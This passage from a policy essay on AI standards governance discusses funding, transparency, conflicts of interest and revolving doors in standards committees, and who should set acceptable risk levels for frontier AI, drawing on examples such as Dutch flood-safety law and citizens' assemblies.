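Funding helps more people take part in standards work. The EU's grants to its four representative organisations grew between 2015 and 2023, and the organisations took part in more technical work. The Commission says the grants cover most of the organisations' costs, but the organisations still struggle with long procedures and a shortage of skills. It offers no evidence on how often their participation changed a standard.

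The most useful precedent for poorer countries is in food standards. In 2003 two UN agencies set up a trust fund to pay for officials from developing countries to attend meetings of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which wrote the sardine standard that Peru used against the EU. A successor fund has concentrated since 2016 on building expertise in those countries instead. AI standards bodies would do well to pay for both attendance and expertise from the start, because attending meetings doesn't help officials who have no experience of model evaluations.

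The evidence on publishing minutes is fairly encouraging. In 1993 members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that the public would eventually be able to read transcripts of their meetings. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared the discussions before and after. Less experienced members became more likely to conform, but they also prepared better, and on balance the second effect seemed to be stronger. The Fed waits about five years to release its transcripts, which would be far too long for AI, but a standards committee could publish minutes after a few months. The Internet Engineering Task Force goes much further and publishes its drafts, mailing lists and minutes for free, so openness is clearly compatible with technical work. (Most of its participants still work for companies.)

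A committee should also publish its reasons for rejecting substantial comments. This would help show whether companies' objections fare better than equally good ones from charities.

Disclosing interests is easy, but it can make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount their advice enough. JTC 21 should still publish affiliations, because nobody can study its balance otherwise, but readers shouldn't assume that a disclosed interest is harmless.

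Limiting how many members can come from one employer would deal with part of the problem directly. The UN's Scientific Panel allows no more than two, a rule that would have halved Microsoft's and IBM's presence on JTC 21. The AI Act's Advisory Forum balances interests differently. In November its members elected two co-chairs, one for non-commercial views and one for commercial (Uuk). Balance is easier to agree on there because the Forum only gives advice.

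There is good evidence that the prospect of a future job affects overseers' decisions. A 2018 paper by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Rules against such moves also need enforcement, and a short waiting period that someone checks is probably better than an unenforced long ban. When the EU Ombudsman reviewed 15 EU agencies, only four were checking whether former staff followed the restrictions on their new jobs, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

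Most of this evidence comes from other fields. Publishing affiliations, minutes and reasons for decisions is worth trying first, because it costs little and would make it possible to tell whether the more expensive remedies work.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even if committees improve, they could be the wrong place for some decisions. Experts can treat the likelihood that a model helps someone make a pathogen as a technical question, even if the answer is very uncertain. But deciding whether a chance of one in 10,000 a year is acceptable means judging who should bear the risk and for what benefit, and neither experts nor the companies that would profit have special authority on that.

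In the opening letter, the Ombudsman notes that standards for high-risk AI involve "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. Galvagna (2023) writes in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make such choices about rights. On 1 December, Greece's digital minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, told other EU ministers that governments can't let technology companies decide how much risk societies can bear, according to Newsit's *Παπαστεργίου*. He also proposed using Europe's publicly supported AI computing centres to help the AI Office test safeguards independently.

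Since 2017, Dutch law has aimed to ensure that by 2050 nobody living behind a dike has more than a one-in-100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. Parliament approved that limit, and engineers work out how strong each dike has to be to meet it. For frontier AI, a legislature could similarly set the limit on risk and leave the tests to a standards committee.

The division would be less clear in practice, because nobody can estimate the risk from a model as well as the Dutch can estimate floods. Technical choices can also involve unstated judgements about risk. If a model fails a dangerous task in all of n independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n. After 30 failures the true rate could still be 10%, while after 300 it is probably below 1%. A committee that settles for 30 attempts to save money accepts more risk on everyone's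 behalf, so it should have to tell the legislature.

Citizens' assemblies can help legislators learn what people would think of such a limit after studying it. These assemblies bring together randomly chosen members of the public to hear evidence and make recommendations. In November, about 150 people from all 27 EU countries finished three months of discussion on democratic resilience, with AI among their topics. They gave the Commission 23 recommendations, according to Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*.

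Citizens' assemblies have a mixed record. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. In France 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate policy in 2020, and the government dropped or weakened many of them. The Irish assembly had a narrow question, and a referendum followed it. An assembly on frontier AI would probably do best with a narrow question too, such as how much evidence of safety a developer must provide before releasing a model that might help with biological weapons. The assembly could advise, but an elected legislature should decide, because voters can remove legislators who get it wrong.

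An elected legislature answers only to its own voters. If Congress or the European Parliament accepted a one-in-10,000 chance of a global disaster, people in Peru and Bangladesh would face the same risk without having voted for anyone who approved it. A treaty could give their governments a say. Until one exists, those governments should at least be able to see the proposed limit and the reasons for it, and to object before it takes effect.
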